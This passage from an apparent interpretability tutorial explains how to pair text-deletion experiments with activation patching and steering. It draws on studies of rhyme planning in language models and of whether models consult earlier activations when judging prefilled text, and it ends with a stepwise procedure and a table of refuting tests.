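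Patching can test a single activation from a piece of reasoning without keeping any of the text. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), the model answers a question once with written reasoning and once without. The experimenter copies an activation from the reasoning into the end of the prompt that asks only for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes activations from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, because some of them still lead the model to the right answer. If an activation from the library solution made the model answer 27 in this test, it would have to carry useful information, but that could be either the 42 or the final 27.

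### Did the model plan the rhyme?

Rhyming couplets provide the clearest example of a question that deleting text leaves open. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a couplet that Anthropic researchers studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Suppose an experimenter deletes "rabbit" and the model writes it again. The model may have chosen "rabbit" before it began the line and picked the other words to lead to it, or it may have written about hunger and looked for a rhyme only at the end. The word should return in both cases, because the first line and "like a starving" are still in the text.

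The two explanations differ in what should happen if someone changes the planned word inside the model before the second line begins. The Anthropic researchers found components of the activations at the line break that seemed to represent "rabbit". When they suppressed these, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to a starving animal. When they inserted a component for "green", the model ended the line with that word, although it does not rhyme. If the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, suppressing "rabbit" at the line break should not have changed the earlier words.

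This evidence came from a small number of examples in one model whose weights are not public. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the idea into a definition that researchers can test in other models. An internal state counts as a plan only if it causes the model to write both a particular word or concept later on and text that prepares for it. Predicting the word with a probe is not enough to show that the model has a plan. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the model needs no plan.

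Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test involves planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word is "accountant". If we deleted "accountant" and the model wrote it again after "an", we still wouldn't know whether it had chosen the noun before the article. Hanna and Ameisen instead looked for features that represented the noun before the model wrote either word. In the Qwen-3 models, setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. In couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that they planned the line around the rhyme, so a rhyme that returns after deletion is poor evidence of planning.

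### Testing for a plan at the line break

Maar and colleagues devised a deletion that tests whether a model fits the earlier words of a line to its rhyme. They took second lines written by 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the last word again. Nothing in the remaining text required a rhyme. In every model, the new word still belonged to the original rhyme group more often than expected by chance, so the rest of the line evidently favoured that rhyme. Maar and colleagues estimated the chance rate from how often other rhyme groups appeared.

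They then steered the models towards a different rhyme by changing one activation at the end of the first line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words like "pain", it favoured the ending "sun and rain". When they repeated the deletion test on steered lines, the new rhyme returned about as often as the old one had from ordinary lines. Steering had therefore changed the preparation for the final word as well as the word itself.

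In most models, however, this worked well only at the last word of the first line, such as "brick". Changing the activation there is much like changing the word itself. A model that attends to "brick" as it writes each word of the next line could respond to the change without having stored a plan.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this by comparing the last word with the line break after it. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average. They also patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. The table shows the results for the largest model in each family.

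| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Does patching the line break change the rhyme? | Does patching the last word change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63 per cent of samples | Yes, until about layer 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes, at every layer |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes, at every layer |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break, although a probe could read it in all three models. The 63 per cent figure is uncertain (95 per cent interval: 48 to 78) because it comes from 20 samples for each of five prompt pairs. The difference from the other two models is much larger than that uncertainty.

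In Gemma-3-27B, patching any single attention head had no measurable effect. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46 per cent of samples.

Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal seems to conflict with these results, but their steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether looking back at the rhyme word throughout the line counts as planning.

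### Does the model consult its earlier activations?

When a model says it did not mean to write a prefilled word, it might have recomputed what it would have said or used activations from before the prefill. Detection rates like those Wang and colleagues measured cannot show which it did.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether changing a model's earlier activations would change its account of its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the original sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason for having thought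 of it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle layer and depended on the vector matching the prefilled word. Adding the vector after the prefill did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the vector had not overwritten it.

The model's answer therefore depends on activations from before the prefill, which the text experiment could not have shown. Those activations may not record an intention, however. Adding the vector for "bread" may have made them resemble the activations for a sentence about bread. A model that worked out its answer again from them would then also find "bread" plausible. Lindsey points out that there are many possibilities between recomputing from the raw text and consulting a finished intention.

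In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) used activations from real prompts instead of an added vector. Working with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they paired an open request, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with a request for a particular topic, such as haggis. They began some answers to the open request with "Haggis is" and asked the model to report afterwards whether someone had prefilled the start.

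They then swapped the user message's cached keys and values between the two requests. When the model had chosen its own food, putting in the cache from the request about haggis could make it report a prefill that hadn't happened. This worked for all eight topics, though not at every point they tried. When "Haggis is" had been prefilled, the same swap made the model stop reporting it. They tested this for the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection. The probability of reporting a prefill fell from between 56 and 99 per cent to below 1 per cent for four topics and to 16 per cent for the fifth.

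The swap worked even when made after the model had finished answering, just before it gave its verdict. This left the activations for the answer unchanged, so the model must make the relevant comparison when it has to report on the prefill.

G. and Lindsey interpret the cached entries as a stored intention to write about a topic. A simpler explanation is that the cache for "Describe haggis" also records that the user asked about haggis, which makes an answer about haggis look normal. A better test would use a request that doesn't name haggis but leads the model to choose it.

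G. and Lindsey tested whether the model used surprise to detect prefills, as their text experiments alone might have suggested. A prefill on an unexpected topic had made the model less certain of its later tokens, and steering along directions that represent surprise had changed this uncertainty. They split the effect of the cache swap into a part along these directions and a remainder. The surprise part left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. This is a single dissociation between the model's uncertainty and its verdict. To complete a double dissociation, they would need to show that the remainder changes the verdict without changing the uncertainty.

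### A procedure for pairing the methods

An experimenter can apply both methods to the library sum as follows.

1. Write down the claim and the result that would refute it, including a layer and position if the claim is about an internal state. If the claim is only that the output depends on the deleted sentence, or that the model can restore the 42, the text experiment is enough.
2. Delete the sentence, process the text again and compare the result with the question alone and with a similar deletion that should not matter. *Memory as a cache* (2026) gives an example of such a control. Deleting the block of text that held a needed fact reduced exact retrieval from between 3 and 82 per cent to at most 0.3 per cent, while deleting a neighbouring block changed it by less than 4 percentage points. Look inside the model only if the deletion under study has an effect that the controls lack.
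3. Make a version of the edit that keeps the number of tokens the same, for example by changing "42" to "some". The positions then line up for patching. Check that the model restores the total about as often as it does after the deletion.
4. Use half of the problems to find a promising layer and position, and keep the other half for the test.
5. Leave the sentence out and change the internal state. For example, copy the activation at the full stop after "lends out 15" from a run where the shelves hold 52 books, but leave 23 and 19 in the question. Count how often the model now writes 52 in full continuations, so that the result is comparable with the text experiment.
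6. Repeat the test with an activation from a different sum that also makes 42, and with a random vector of the same length. If single heads or positions have no effect, try groups of them.

The table matches results from text experiments with the internal tests they justify.

| Text result | Claim to test | Internal test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 42 returns more often with the original cache than after a rerun | Later cache entries carry the deleted total | After a rerun, put in later entries from a solution with a total of 52 | The model writes 52 no more often than with entries from a solution with a total of 42 |
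| After a rerun, the restored total follows the numbers in the question | The model works out the total at the full stop and uses it from there | Patch the full stop from a run with a total of 52 | The model still writes 42 |
| The words before a restored word lead up to it | The model chose that word before writing them | Change the chosen word inside the model before the passage begins | The last word changes but the words before it do not |
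| An edit affects how often the model restores the total but not how well it subtracts | Restoring the total has a component of its own | Disable the proposed component and test both tasks, matched for difficulty | Subtraction suffers as much as restoration |
| The model disowns inserted text | It compares the text with earlier activations | Replace those activations with ones that fit the inserted text | The model disowns the text as often as after a replacement that does not fit |

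An apparent lack of effect is convincing only after enough runs. If none of 100 independent runs switches to 52, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. A negative result also counts only against the state that the experimenter tested. If patching the full stop does nothing, the model may still store the total elsewhere. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance which other positions and layers to try, because otherwise no result could refute the claim.
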